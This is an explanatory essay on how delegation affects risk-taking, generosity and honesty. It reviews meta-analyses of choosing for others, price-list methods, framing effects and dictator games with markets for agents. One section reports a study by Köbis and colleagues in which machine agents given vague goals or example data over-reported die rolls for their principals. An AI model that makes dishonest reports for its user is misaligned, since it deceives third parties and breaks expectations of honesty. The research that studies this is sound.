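# How delegation changes risk-taking, honesty and generosity, and which choices show what a person wants

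## Acting through an agent and choosing for another person

People often act through agents such as brokers, lawyers, elected representatives and, increasingly, software. They also choose for others, as when a parent invests a child's savings or a doctor picks a treatment for a patient who cannot speak. In some experiments on these two kinds of choice, people take different risks, give away different amounts or report less honestly than people who act directly for themselves.

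In an invented example, Anna has $10 to divide with a stranger. When an experimenter asks her directly, she gives $3. Later she has to use an agent, who divides the money for her. She can see what each available agent gave in the past, and round after round she keeps the one who gives nothing. Real participants behaved similarly in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), where recipients got significantly less when people hired agents to share money than when people shared it themselves.

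An AI system that learns from Anna's choices cannot fit them all with a single ranking. When she chooses directly, she prefers a split of $7 and $3 to a split of $10 and nothing, but her choice of agent implies the opposite ranking. The system could average the two and give $1.50, an amount Anna never chose in either setting. It could follow whichever choice she made more often, but then the answer would depend on how often someone happened to ask her directly. Or it could treat one choice as the better guide to what she wants, but it would need a reason beyond the choices themselves.

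What Anna did, what she prefers and what a system may do for her are separate questions. We know that she gave $3 and that she kept the agent who gave nothing. Her preference is harder to determine, because she may care about the stranger or may only dislike refusing when the refusal is plainly hers. Knowing her preference would still not settle what a system may do for her, since a system should not file a false tax return even if its user would almost certainly enjoy the proceeds.

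### Four situations

The principal is the person for whom someone makes a choice. The agent is the human or machine that makes the choice or carries it out, and an AI delegate is an AI system in that role. Economists usually explain delegation by efficiency, because the agent is better at the task. They have mostly studied how to keep an agent acting in the principal's interest when, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) puts it, the two sides' goals may diverge and they hold unequal information and risk. A choice can also affect people who are neither principal nor agent, such as the stranger who receives Anna's $3.

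"Delegation" and "choosing for others" together take in at least four situations, which differ in who does what.

| Situation | Who chooses | Who bears the result | Who knows what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing for another person | The agent | The principal, and in some designs the agent too | The agent knows the options but often has to guess the principal's tastes |
| Selecting an agent | The principal picks the agent, who then makes the actual choice | The principal and any third party | The principal knows something of the agent's record; the agent may not know why she picked him |
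| Instructing an agent | The principal sets the instruction; the agent fills in whatever it leaves open | The principal and any third party | The principal knows what she asked for, and more or less of what the agent will do with it |
| Making choices from which a machine learns | The principal now, the machine later | The principal and any third party, both times | The machine has the choices without the reasons; the principal may not know that her choices serve as data |

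Choosing for another person is also called surrogate choice. Researchers usually measure the self-other difference, the gap between what someone chooses for herself and what she chooses for another in the same task. In some designs, the chooser also has something at stake. Vieider, Villegas-Palacio and colleagues, in *Risk taking for oneself and others*, studied people who decided for themselves and another person at once, with equal payoffs, so a careless choice would have hurt the chooser too. In other designs, only the other person gains or loses.

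A principal can select an agent without saying what they want. In one study in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants looked at the past reports of several human or machine agents, some honest and some not, and picked one to report for them. Participants who wanted false reports could pick a dishonest agent instead of asking for them.

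In the main studies, participants gave instructions instead. Some wrote rules that told the machine what number to report for each possible roll of a die. Others set a goal on a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", picked one of three ready-made sets of example reports as training data, or wrote to the agent in ordinary language. The form the instruction takes, called the instruction interface, determines how much the principal has to spell out. A principal who writes rules specifies every false report herself, while one who uses the dial leaves the machine to decide which rolls to over-report and by how much.

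In the last situation, a machine learns from a person's choices, but the person need not be instructing it. Han and colleagues describe a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates learn how each resident tends to vote and stand in when that resident is absent. In the model, the results were close to those under full turnout. A resident who votes for a playground is trying to get a playground, and may not think about what a machine will learn from her vote. By contrast, the participants who picked a training set in the study by Köbis and colleagues knew they were telling a machine what to do.

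People confuse these situations partly because the same act can belong to two of them. When Anna keeps the agent who gives nothing, she is selecting an agent. If software logs her choice and later divides money for her, she has also supplied it with data. Another reason is that people use the word "delegating" loosely. In the group experiments that Han and colleagues review, it covers both participants who selected a ready-made agent and those who programmed their own, though only the second group had to write down how the agent should behave.

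### Whose behaviour the experiments record

Researchers who study risk mostly observe the agent, the person who chooses for someone else. They offer her a gamble, tell her that another person will receive the outcome, and compare her choice with what she or a similar person chooses for herself. The person who bears the risk typically does nothing except receive the money.

Studies of giving and lying mostly observe the principal rather than the agent. They record which agent she hires, what she tells it, and whether she acts differently when she has to do the task herself. Some studies observe both principal and agent. For the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues recruited 390 people to write instructions and another 975 to receive and carry them out.

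The two literatures therefore measure different things, and a result from one does not transfer to the other. If people take larger gambles with a stranger's money than with their own, that shows how agents behave but not what the stranger wanted. If people give less when they can hire someone to do the giving, that is a fact about principals. It does not show that agents are selfish by nature, since an agent may give little because principals keep hiring those who do. An AI delegate fits neither literature neatly, because it acts as an agent but most of what it can learn from is the behaviour of principals.

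### Reading a preference off a choice

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. If Anna takes the apple when she could have had the pear, the observer concludes that she prefers the apple. This inference doesn't settle whether that preference is the one that should count once errors are set aside, and theories of true preference disagree about that. *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* (Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, 2018) describes a single choice between two options as the "gold standard", because a preference is a ranking of one thing against another. But a single choice gives very little information, so experimenters use tools that extract more, and each tool relies on its own assumptions.

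Experimenters can measure a person's attitude to risk with a price list, which estimates the certainty equivalent of a gamble, the sure amount that the person values exactly as much as the gamble. For example, Anna might be offered a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing. On each line of the list, she chooses between this gamble and a sure amount, which rises from $1 on the first line to $9 on the last. She takes the gamble against $1, $2 and $3, and the sure money from $4 upwards. Her certainty equivalent lies between $3 and $4, and a common convention is to take the midpoint, $3.50. The gamble is worth $5 on average, so she would give up about $1.50 to avoid the risk. If she fills in the same list for a stranger and switches between $4 and $5, the certainty equivalent she sets for him is $4.50. The self-other difference is $1, with Anna taking more risk for the stranger than for herself.

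This reading assumes that she switches only once, as most people do. Freeman and colleagues gave 47 people only one standard list, with a sure $3 on it, and 43 of them switched once. The reading also assumes that she treats each line as though it were the only one, which the evidence supports less well. Experimenters normally pay for one line, drawn at random. Freeman and colleagues, whose lists varied the odds of the gamble and held the safe option fixed, asked some online workers to choose once between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. Only 23% took the gamble, compared with 45% of those who faced the same choice as one line of a list.

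Their explanation is that the random draw makes the sure option uncertain. Imagine a list of two lines, each with an even chance of deciding the payment. On one line a person prefers a 90% chance of $4 to a sure $3. Even if she picks a sure $3 on the other line, she has a 5% chance of going home with nothing, so if certainty attracted her to that option, she has less reason to take it. Consistent with this, the list made no statistically significant difference (38% against 30%) when the safer option was itself a gamble. The list may therefore make people look more willing to take risks than a single choice would. A comparison between choosing for oneself and choosing for another holds only if the list shifts both sets of answers by about the same amount. Freeman and colleagues recommend adding a control group that makes just the one choice.

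In the dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much of it to pass to a recipient, who has no say. Anna's choice to give $3 out of $10 is an example. If only the amounts of money affected her choice, it shows that she prefers keeping $7 and giving $3 to every other possible split, including keeping everything. But the way the options are described can also affect what people choose. Han and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 dictator game experiments in which the emotional tone of the words for giving nothing, giving half and giving everything helped to explain how much people gave on average.

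When an agent makes the split, Anna chooses an agent rather than an amount. For example, she might choose between one who gave $3 last time and one who gave nothing. To tell from her choice what she wants, an observer must also assume that she expected each agent to give the same amount again.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a report of 6 earned nothing. The experimenters could not tell whether a given student had lied, but they could compare the group's reports with the even split expected from honest reporting, about 16.7% for each number.

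Among 389 first-time participants, 6.4% reported a 6, which paid nothing. Lying to report a 6 would earn no money, so we can suppose that all of these people were honest. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the honest share of the group is about six times 6.4%, or 39%. Another 35% reported a 5, the highest-paying roll, which is about 18 percentage points more than chance would produce. People who would claim a 5 whatever they rolled sometimes do roll one, so multiplying the excess by 6/5 to include those rolls puts their share at 22%. This assumes that no one who rolled a 5 reported something lower. Both figures are best read as upper limits. Reports of a 4, at 27%, were also more common than chance would produce, so some people evidently lied without claiming the maximum.

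An honest report of a low number may show that a person is willing to give up money to tell the truth, or it may come from someone who never thought of lying. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess how others had reported, 12 guessed an even spread, as if nobody would cheat. They also told 34 people to name their own payment, with no die and no rule to break, and five took less than the full 5 francs. Some people apparently do not like to look greedy, which could also account for part of the giving in dictator games. Behaviour also changed with repetition. Among 111 people who did the task twice, the share reporting a 4 or a 5 rose from 52% to 77%.

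Köbis and colleagues changed the task so that they could see which participants reported honestly. Participants saw ten rolls on a computer screen and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same series, 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3, so an honest reporter earned 35 cents, 25 cents less than someone who reported a 6 every time. The drawback is that participants had less privacy than they would have rolling a physical die, which tends to make reports more honest.

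When an agent does the reporting, a false report could reflect what the principal wanted or how the agent interpreted a vague request. Köbis and colleagues therefore also asked principals who gave instructions in ordinary language what they expected the agent to report for each of the ten rolls. The researchers acknowledge that people may claim to have expected more honest reports than they really did.

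## Taking risks on behalf of someone else

Experiments can test the common belief that we take more risk with other people's money than with our own. The financial crisis of 2008 strengthened this belief, because critics accused bankers of gambling with their clients' savings. But many bankers earned bonuses when a gamble succeeded and lost little when it failed, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether choosing for someone else changes a person's attitude to risk. In an experiment, researchers can remove the bonus and measure the self-other difference on its own.

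### The average difference is close to zero

*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It reported each effect size as g, the average choice for others minus the average choice for oneself, divided by the standard deviation of the choices. A positive g means that people took more risk for others. Across all the studies, g was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.092 to 0.109), so there is no sign of a general tendency to take more or less risk for others.

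Differences did appear when Batteux and colleagues separated the studies by domain and, for money, by whether participants stood to gain or to lose.

| Kind of decision | Effect sizes | g (positive = more risk for others) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpersonal | 9 | 0.554 | 0.285 to 0.823 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.267 | −0.430 to −0.105 |
| Financial, all | 54 | 0.010 | −0.099 to 0.120 |
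| Financial, gains only | 24 | 0.163 | −0.003 to 0.328 |
| Financial, gain with a possible loss | 18 | −0.020 | −0.202 to 0.162 |
| Financial, losses only | 12 | −0.264 | −0.507 to −0.022 |

If choices follow a bell curve, a g of 0.554 means that a random person choosing for someone else takes more risk than a random person choosing for herself about 65% of the time. For medical decisions, this happens about 43% of the time.

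The interpersonal effect is the largest, but every study of it used or adapted scenarios from a single 2003 paper by Beisswanger and colleagues. Participants imagined situations such as deciding whether to ask out a possible partner. The effect may therefore come from those scenarios rather than from relationships in general. The interpersonal and medical choices were all hypothetical. Many of the financial studies paid real money, though usually small amounts, and among the financial studies, using real rather than hypothetical money made no detectable difference to the self-other gap.

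The split between gains and losses concerns the frame, the way a choice presents its outcomes. In *Who's been framed?* (Ziegler and Tunney, 2015), participants learned that a sum such as £150 was at stake and that they could not keep all of it. They could gamble or take a sure option, described either as keeping £100 or as losing £50. Both descriptions leave the person with £100. When participants chose for themselves, they gambled 36.5% of the time in the gain frame and 60.9% in the loss frame. When they chose for others, the figures were 39.9% and 57.9%. They therefore gambled slightly more often for others than for themselves in the gain frame, and slightly less often in the loss frame. The wording changed choices by about 24 percentage points for oneself and 18 for others. The financial rows of the table follow the same pattern, although the result for gains just misses statistical significance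 (p = .054).

Domain and frame are hard to separate in these data because all 12 effects for pure losses come from financial studies, while all seven effects for a loss with a possible gain, such as a treatment that may or may not cure an illness, come from medical ones. People may be careful with a friend's health because it is health or because illness is a loss. When Batteux and colleagues put all the factors into one regression, the difference between gain and loss frames was clear (p = .004), but the difference between medical and financial decisions was less certain (p = .057).

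*Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) is another meta-analysis. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gives its average effect as d = 0.10, on a scale almost identical to g. If the sign has the same meaning as in the table, people take slightly more risk for others, and someone choosing for another person would take more risk than someone choosing for themselves about 53 times in 100. This average is just inside the interval that Batteux and colleagues found for all studies, so the two meta-analyses differ little on the average. Polman and Wu also found large differences between kinds of decision. According to Mayiwar, their values for studies with high-stakes hypothetical scenarios ranged from −0.66 to −0.78.

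An earlier meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov leaned towards more caution when people chose for others. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), gives a difference of 0.33 in that direction across 14 effects where losses were possible, and no significant difference across 14 effects with gains only. Atanasov covered only research from before 2012, but like Batteux and colleagues he found that the gap depends on whether people can lose.

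Most of this research used students and other members of the public, who rarely decide for strangers. Mayiwar ran four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people working in Norway, including financial advisers, municipal leaders and hospital leaders. The advisers considered a pension investment for themselves or a client, and the two groups of leaders considered layoffs that affected themselves or a colleague. All four groups took more risk when the options were framed as losses, but choices for oneself and for others did not differ consistently. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.25 to 0.39, depending on the group. They are therefore evidence against effects like −0.66 in professional settings, but they could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.10.

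### Why people might choose differently for others

One explanation is that people are less loss-averse for others, meaning that they give less extra weight to losses over gains of the same size. Demnitz (2020), in *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others*, puts the usual ratio at about two to one. At that ratio, Anna would accept a coin flip that could lose her $50 only if it could also win her at least $100. If she weighed a stranger's losses only one and a half times as heavily as his gains, she would accept the same gamble for him once the prize reached $75. With a $90 prize, she would refuse the gamble for herself but take it for the stranger.

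This account predicts a difference between choices for oneself and for others only in mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss. Loss aversion plays no role when people can only win. According to Demnitz's review, a 2014 study by Andersson and colleagues found this pattern, with participants taking more risk for others when they could lose as well as win, and the same risk when they could only win. Evan Polman also found more risk-taking for others in two experiments with mixed gambles. But Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider found no difference for mixed gambles, and neither did Vieider and colleagues, whose participants shared the outcome with the other person. Eriksen and Kvaløy found more caution for others in an investment task. The meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues is stronger evidence against the account. Weaker loss aversion should show up in its 18 financial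 effects for mixed gambles, but their average is −0.020.

A related but broader account is that people may feel less fear or excitement about outcomes they will not experience. Their choices for others should then be closer to the options with the highest average payoff. By that standard, most people are too cautious over gains and too bold over losses, so the account predicts that they will take more risk for others over gains and less over losses. The results of Ziegler and Tunney and the financial averages both fit this prediction. The emotional part of the account has weaker support. Mayiwar asked participants how aroused they had felt and how far they had relied on intuition or analysis, and found no difference between those who chose for themselves and those who chose for others.

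A third view, studied by economists including Gary Charness, Matthew Jackson and Pahlke's group, is that responsibility makes people careful. If Anna loses the stranger's money, she may have to justify herself to him, so she chooses the safer option. In its simplest form, this view predicts that people will always take less risk for others, especially when someone will check the result. Some evidence supports this view, including an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann that Batteux and colleagues describe. People in it took more risk for others, but not when the researchers made them accountable. The caution in medical decisions also fits, since a doctor may fear a lawsuit or a grieving family.

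Other evidence does not suggest that accountability makes people more cautious for others. Demnitz asked participants to decide, from weather forecasts, whether to pay for salting roads, and had half of them justify their decisions. Among those who decided for an unknown participant, having to justify the decision reduced caution. *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People* scored participants from 0, for always taking the risky option, to 1, for always taking the sure one. When the stakes were large, people averaged 0.55 for themselves and 0.67 for others. Drawing attention to accountability should have raised the score for others, but it averaged 0.63 when the researchers stressed accountability to the family and 0.62 when they stressed legal accountability. With small stakes and no such prompt, people averaged 0.76 for themselves and 0.78 for others.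 Perhaps people are more careful for others mainly when a lot is at stake, which would help explain why studies with a few dollars find so little difference.

Pahlke and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea that people are simply more cautious for others. In Demnitz's summary, their participants took less risk for others over gains but more over losses. Blame could explain both patterns. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people choosing for others seek sure gains because they can take credit for them, and avoid sure losses because they would be blamed for them. If a gamble fails, they can point to bad luck. Blame should therefore strengthen the usual caution over gains and risk-taking over losses, while muted emotion should weaken both. Blame fits Pahlke and colleagues' data better, but muted emotion better fits the financial averages in the meta-analysis.

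In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) use social values theory to argue that people choose for others according to what their society values in that kind of situation, but weigh many other things as well when choosing for themselves. For example, people should encourage a friend who hesitates to ask someone out, but urge caution if the friend is about to do something dangerous. The theory therefore predicts that whether people take more risk for others than for themselves will depend on the domain. Earlier studies had found bolder choices for others where people value risk-taking. To look for the reverse, Stone and colleagues gave participants scenarios about physical safety as well as romance. Some participants chose for themselves, some chose for a friend, and some predicted what the friend would choose. The researchers expected people to make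 safer choices for a friend than for themselves in the physical safety scenarios.

This is the only one of these explanations that readily accounts for the split between interpersonal and medical decisions. But researchers often have to guess what people value. Batteux and colleagues point out that it is unclear which value applies to small financial gambles, so the theory is compatible with a null result there but did not predict one. It also does little to explain why people choose differently when the same sum of money is described as a loss.

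People may sometimes play safe for others out of unkindness. If a gamble pays more on average than the safe option, Anna lowers the stranger's expected winnings by choosing the safe option for him. *Antisocial motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* (Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig, 2019) found that participants classified as prosocial chose similarly for themselves and others. The researchers attribute the limited risk-taking for others to antisocial motives. They think uncertainty makes such motives easier to act on, because participants behaved less antisocially once it was removed. How people learn the odds may also matter. *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, in decisions about gains, people were more cautious for others than for themselves when they learned about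 the options from experience, but not when they read a description.

None of these explanations depends on people giving others the risk they would want. Sujoy Chakravarty and colleagues found that management students in India were less risk-averse when choosing for others, but thought the difference did not come from trying to match the other person's risk attitude. The experiments therefore don't settle whose risk attitude a delegate should use.

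### When choosing for someone else costs money

In most of these experiments, a participant who doesn't care about the other person can give any answer without losing any money. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) therefore compares the usual design with one in which the chooser has to give up some of her own money to benefit the other person. The researchers recruited 300 American adults online and analysed the answers of 267, excluding those who had chosen a plainly worse option at least twice. Each participant completed 20 price lists, half about risk and half about delayed payments. The other person was an online worker of similar age and education, recruited afterwards. One in five participants received a bonus based on a randomly drawn line from one of their lists.

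In the design with skin in the game, people give up their own money to benefit a stranger. Suppose that Anna first fills in a list for herself and is indifferent between a sure $9 and a 50% chance of $18.50. The researchers then double both amounts and use them in two more lists. On one, she chooses between a sure $18 for the stranger and an amount for herself that rises from $0 to $26. On the other, the stranger's option is a 50% chance of $37. Say she gives up at most $10 so that the stranger gets the sure $18, but at most $7 so that he gets the gamble. She valued the sure money and the gamble equally for herself but values the sure money more for him, so she is more risk-averse for him than for herself.

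In the design without skin in the game, Anna completes only one more list, and her choices on it don't affect her own payment. She chooses between a 50% chance of $18.50 for the stranger and a rising sure amount for him. If she switches to the sure amount at $11, her certainty equivalent for him is higher than her own $9, so she counts as less risk-averse for him than for herself.

The researchers ran each design with a 50% gamble and again with an 80% gamble. The table shows how they classified participants. The rows for designs in which participants had their own stake in the outcome exclude selfish people.

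| Design | More risk-averse for the other | Equally risk-averse | More risk-averse for oneself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin in the game, 50% gamble | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| Skin in the game, 80% gamble | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| No skin in the game, 50% gamble | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| No skin in the game, 80% gamble | 36% | 8% | 56% |

When people had a stake in the outcome of their choices for someone else, the largest group was more cautious for the other person than for themselves, though it was never a majority. When Agranov and colleagues ignored differences of $1 or less, the group with the same attitude to risk for both grew to more than 40% and became the largest. Without a stake in the outcome, a clear majority were more cautious for themselves.

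Selfish participants don't seem to explain the reversal, because removing them barely changed the results. Agranov and colleagues counted participants as selfish in the risk tasks if, in at least two of six questions, they preferred any chance of money for themselves to any benefit for the other person. Of the 267 participants, 54 (20%) met this definition. The usual design can't identify them, because participants never have to give anything up. With the 50% gamble, it classified half of them as more risk-averse for themselves. Among the remaining participants, 63% still appeared more cautious for themselves with that gamble, compared with 60% of the full sample.

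Agranov and colleagues conclude that even people who care about others choose differently when they have to pay. They think the usual design misses these people's real preferences because it separates the choice from the chooser's own interests. Differences between the questions may also have contributed to the result. In the design without a cost, the list for oneself changed both options from line to line, while the list for the other person kept the gamble fixed. Freeman and colleagues' work on price lists suggests that such details may shift answers. The costly design compares two lists of the same form, but it doubles the amounts for the 50% gamble and multiplies them by 1.5 for the 80% gamble. Anyone who becomes more cautious as amounts grow would look more cautious when choosing for the other person.

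Selfishness could also affect these choices more subtly. Agranov and colleagues discuss a 2016 experiment by Christine Exley, in which people were less willing to give to a charity when it might receive nothing, using the risk as an excuse to be selfish. Anna may likewise pay $10 to give the stranger a sure $18 but only $7 to give him a gamble, because she can tell herself that he would probably have got nothing from the gamble anyway. When both options go to the stranger, she has no money of her own to protect and needs no excuse. She would therefore seem more cautious on his behalf when her own money is at stake than when it isn't, even if her view of how much risk he should bear stayed the same. Agranov and colleagues regard Exley's question as separate from theirs, and their design doesn't rule out this explanation.

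To measure the size of the difference, they assumed that a sum of money is worth that sum raised to a power. A power of 1 means that a person cares only about the average payoff, and a lower power means more risk aversion. From the costly choices, they estimated a power of 0.62 for the chooser's own money and 0.55 for the other person's. Take a 50% chance of $20, which pays $10 on average:

- **For oneself:** the gamble is worth 0.5 × 20^0.62, or about 3.20. The sure amount with the same value is about $6.54, because 6.54^0.62 is also about 3.20.
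- **For the other person:** the gamble is worth 0.5 × 20^0.55, or about 2.60. The sure amount with the same value is about $5.67.

An average chooser would therefore swap the gamble for $6.54 when choosing for herself, but would accept as little as $5.67, or 87 cents less, when choosing for the other person. The choices without a cost give powers of 0.63 for herself and 0.67 for the other person, which value the same gamble at about $6.66 and $7.11. This difference is in the opposite direction, but it is not statistically significant (p = .27).

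Agranov and colleagues then tested both sets of estimates on held-out choices between a sure amount for the participant and a gamble for the other person. The estimates from costly choices predicted these with significantly less error (p < .01), though the researchers do not report how much less. The test favors the costly method because the held-out choices also required participants to weigh their own money against a gamble for someone else. A fairer test would include choices that cost the chooser nothing, such as those of a trustee who picks investments for a client at a fixed fee.

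The estimates have another weakness. With these powers, a sure $18 for the other person is worth about as much to the chooser as $13 of her own. No risk is involved, so the difference reflects how much less she cares about his money. Agranov and colleagues include a separate term for this in a theoretical example, but the formula behind the estimates has none, so a lower power has to represent both indifference and caution. This may be why 81% of participants appear more risk-averse for the other person when the researchers estimate a power for each individual, compared with 39% to 45% in the table. The table avoids the problem because someone who cares less about the stranger will pay less for both his sure money and his gamble. To teach an AI system Anna's attitude to risk from choices like these, a developer would first have to separate how cautious she is for the stranger from how little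 she is willing to pay for him.

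## Giving money through an agent

Researchers who study giving look at whether a stranger receives less when a principal has an agent divide the money.

Several of these experiments build on the one by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, who added a market for agents to the dictator game. In each of 12 rounds, a principal had $10 to divide with a recipient. Some principals divided it themselves. Others had to let an agent divide it. The experimenters assigned these principals an agent at random for the first round, and after that they could keep their agent or switch to another. Agents earned money for each principal who chose them, but nothing from the money they kept for a principal. An agent would therefore have earned most by sharing half if principals had preferred that.

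Most principals preferred agents who shared less. They kept an agent who had shared less than $1 in 90% of cases, and an agent who had shared $5 in only 39%. In rounds 5 to 8, direct givers shared an average of $2.32, or 23% of the money, while agents shared less than half as much, $1.11. The direct givers were a little below the usual average for dictator games. *Essays on Delegation and Social Norms* (Ezquerra Guerra, 2017) cites a meta-analysis of more than 120 studies in which people gave away 28% on average.

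Even so, 39% is quite a high share to have stayed, since a principal who cared only about money had good reason to leave an agent who had just given half of it away. Some of them may have wanted an even split. Others may have thought that the next agent would be no better, or may not have bothered to switch.

Principals in this design judged agents by their past behaviour, so they could have been unsure what an agent would do next. In another experiment, Hamman and colleagues had agents announce how much they intended to share. Recipients still got less when agents decided ($0.65) than when principals gave directly ($1.71), so uncertainty about what agents would do is unlikely to explain the low giving. The announcements don't seem to have widened the gap either. Both kinds of giving were lower than in the main experiment, but the difference between them was about the same ($1.06, compared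 with $1.21 in the main experiment).

### Selection, guesswork and norms

Giving could fall in at least three ways when principals use agents. Principals may select selfish agents. Agents may guess that principals want to keep the money, and share little even before any principal could drop them. Or everyone may get used to small amounts, until sharing $1 looks normal. Recipients may get the same amount in each case, but what we can infer about the principal depends on the cause. If Anna would have been happy for her agent to share $3, but he shares nothing because he thinks she wants to keep it all, his behaviour is a poor guide to her preference.

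Selection alone could produce a large fall in the average amount shared. Suppose there are two agents who never change their behaviour, one who always shares $0.50 and one who always shares $5. Half of the principals start with each, so recipients get $2.75 on average. As in the experiment, principals stay with the stingy agent 90% of the time and with the generous one 39% of the time. In this example, anyone who leaves one agent joins the other. By the second round, 76% of principals have the stingy agent and the average has dropped to $1.60. It falls to $1.17 by the fourth round and eventually settles at $1.13. This is very close to the real figure of $1.11, but the match depends on the amounts chosen for the example. The calculation shows only that a low average is not evidence that agents changed their behaviour or that anyone's norms shifted.

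Some of the agents did behave strategically, however. They gave everything away in the last round, when no principal could hire them again, so they had apparently been sharing little before then to keep their clients. Giving away someone else's $10 cost them nothing, so they might have been less generous with their own money.

Two sessions also had high sharing, against the general pattern. Selection can reduce sharing only if principals who want to keep more money can switch to a stingy agent. If all the available agents share a lot, an agent may never discover that sharing less would bring him more business. These two sessions matter more than the number of people in them suggests, because participants in a session react to each other over many rounds. Their choices are therefore not independent, and a whole session is closer to a single observation than to a dozen.

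Hamman and colleagues also ran a version without competition between agents. In such a design, a generous agent can't lose business to a rival who shares less, so selection can't explain low sharing. The design still can't separate guesswork from norms, since an agent who shares little may be guessing what would please his principal or doing what he thinks is usual.

The best evidence for norms is that principals who had used agents kept giving little when they decided for themselves again. No agent was involved in these choices, so neither selection nor an agent's guesses can directly explain them. But the principals had already played many rounds, and giving can decline with repetition even when people decide for themselves. A fair test therefore has to compare them with direct givers who have played as many rounds.

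When Hamman and colleagues let principals choose between using an agent and deciding for themselves, 60% decided for themselves. This counts somewhat against the view that people want agents as cover for selfishness, because most of these principals gave up the cover as soon as they could. Perhaps they no longer needed it after seeing so many small amounts, or they wanted control over the money. It is hard to tell from the amounts alone whether blame and self-image matter here.

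Szymczak (2026), in *Delegated social responsibility*, tested whether managers left to their own discretion are generous to outsiders at the owner's expense. Agents who were not competing for clients received a flat wage and chose how hard to work and how much to transfer to or from a third party. On average, they took money from the third party, and agents with more prosocial traits gave no more than the others. Principals could set targets but not enforce them, yet the terms of the contract systematically affected both effort and transfers. Szymczak interprets this as loyalty that responds to norms. It suggests that agents follow what a principal seems to want even when they can't lose her to a rival. But the principals' targets in this experiment were ethically constrained, so an agent who follows a principal's wishes need not become as selfish as possible.

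Agents' own tastes also matter. Ezquerra Guerra describes a 2016 experiment by Bottino, García-Muñoz and Kujal in which principals had to use either a male or a female agent. Female agents shared more, and principals of both sexes chose them less often as a result. These agents lost money by sharing, so the market did not fully determine their behaviour.

### When principals can keep the decision

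Outside the laboratory, principals can often choose whether to use an agent. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals chose each round whether to split the money themselves or have an agent do it. They kept the decision nearly half the time, and principals who kept it gave recipients less than agents did. In an earlier version of the study, in Ezquerra Guerra's thesis, principals who decided for themselves shared an average of £3.14 out of £10, and agents shared an average of £3.83.

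The thesis experiments took place at Middlesex University London, with 236 participants. In some sessions, principals had to use an agent in all 12 rounds, as in the main part of Hamman and colleagues' experiment. In others, they had no agents and played an ordinary dictator game. Each session with agents had two agents and three or four principals. Agents started with £5, lost 30p in every round and earned 15p for each principal who chose them, so an agent needed two principals to break even. With at most four principals in a session, one agent could make a profit only if the other made a loss.

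When principals had to use agents, recipients again got significantly less than in the ordinary dictator game, and principals again favoured agents who shared little. The agents they kept had shared an average of £1.81 in the previous round, compared with £3.88 for those they dropped. Ezquerra Guerra's estimates of the chance of switching imply that a principal would have about a 78% chance of staying with an agent who had shared nothing, and about a 47% chance of staying with one who had shared £5. Hamman and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction.

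When principals could also decide for themselves, they reacted even less to the amount shared. By the same method, they would stick with whoever had made the last decision about 58% of the time if that person had shared nothing, and 42% if that person had shared £5. Agents therefore gained less by sharing little, and they did not drive each other's sharing down. About half of the principals did not use an agent in any given round, so each agent had on average 0.9 principals instead of 1.7 and lost money. This might have made agents compete harder for the remaining clients, but perhaps they had too few to learn what principals wanted.

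Ezquerra Guerra thought agents might compete less if they knew that the principal was also a competitor, so she ran some sessions in which the instructions did not mention that principals could make the split themselves. The average amount shared was almost identical (£3.49 against £3.47 in the sessions where agents knew), and she combined the two sets of sessions. This was a fairly weak test, because the instructions still told agents that a principal could decide whether to delegate, and an agent could easily guess who would divide the money otherwise. The gap between agents and principals also differed between the two sets. Where agents knew about the principal's option, they shared £3.70 and principals shared £3.28, which is not a significant difference (p = .20). Where the instructions left it out, agents shared £4.00 and principals £2.89. The finding that agents are more generous than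 principals who keep the decision therefore comes largely from this second, smaller set of sessions, which had 22 principals.

The gap between £3.14 and £3.83 is also weak evidence of how using an agent affects a given person, because principals chose which group to be in. If Anna wants to keep all £10, she can ensure that by deciding herself, whereas an agent might give half away. Someone content with a fair split has less reason to decide for themselves. Consistent with this, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal report that people who delegated in more than half of the rounds transferred significantly more on average than people who delegated less often.

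A better comparison is with the ordinary dictator game in the same laboratory, where nobody could delegate. In the thesis, principals who chose not to delegate shared less than these direct givers, while agents shared about the same (p = .99 in a rank-based test). A quantile regression, however, estimated that direct givers shared about £1 more than agents. Neither result suggests that the option to delegate makes people more generous than having to decide directly. But making delegation optional did prevent most of the fall in giving that came with compulsory agents.

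This result depended heavily on experience. Ezquerra Guerra had another 70 people play six rounds with compulsory agents, then six in which agents were optional. Recipients got little in the first half and little in the second, as Hamman and colleagues had found with eight compulsory rounds and four optional ones. Recipients got much more when principals had the same options from the start. Ezquerra Guerra thinks that people get used to a lower social norm and carry it over. Selection may also have contributed, since principals in the second half already knew which agents were stingy and could keep using them.

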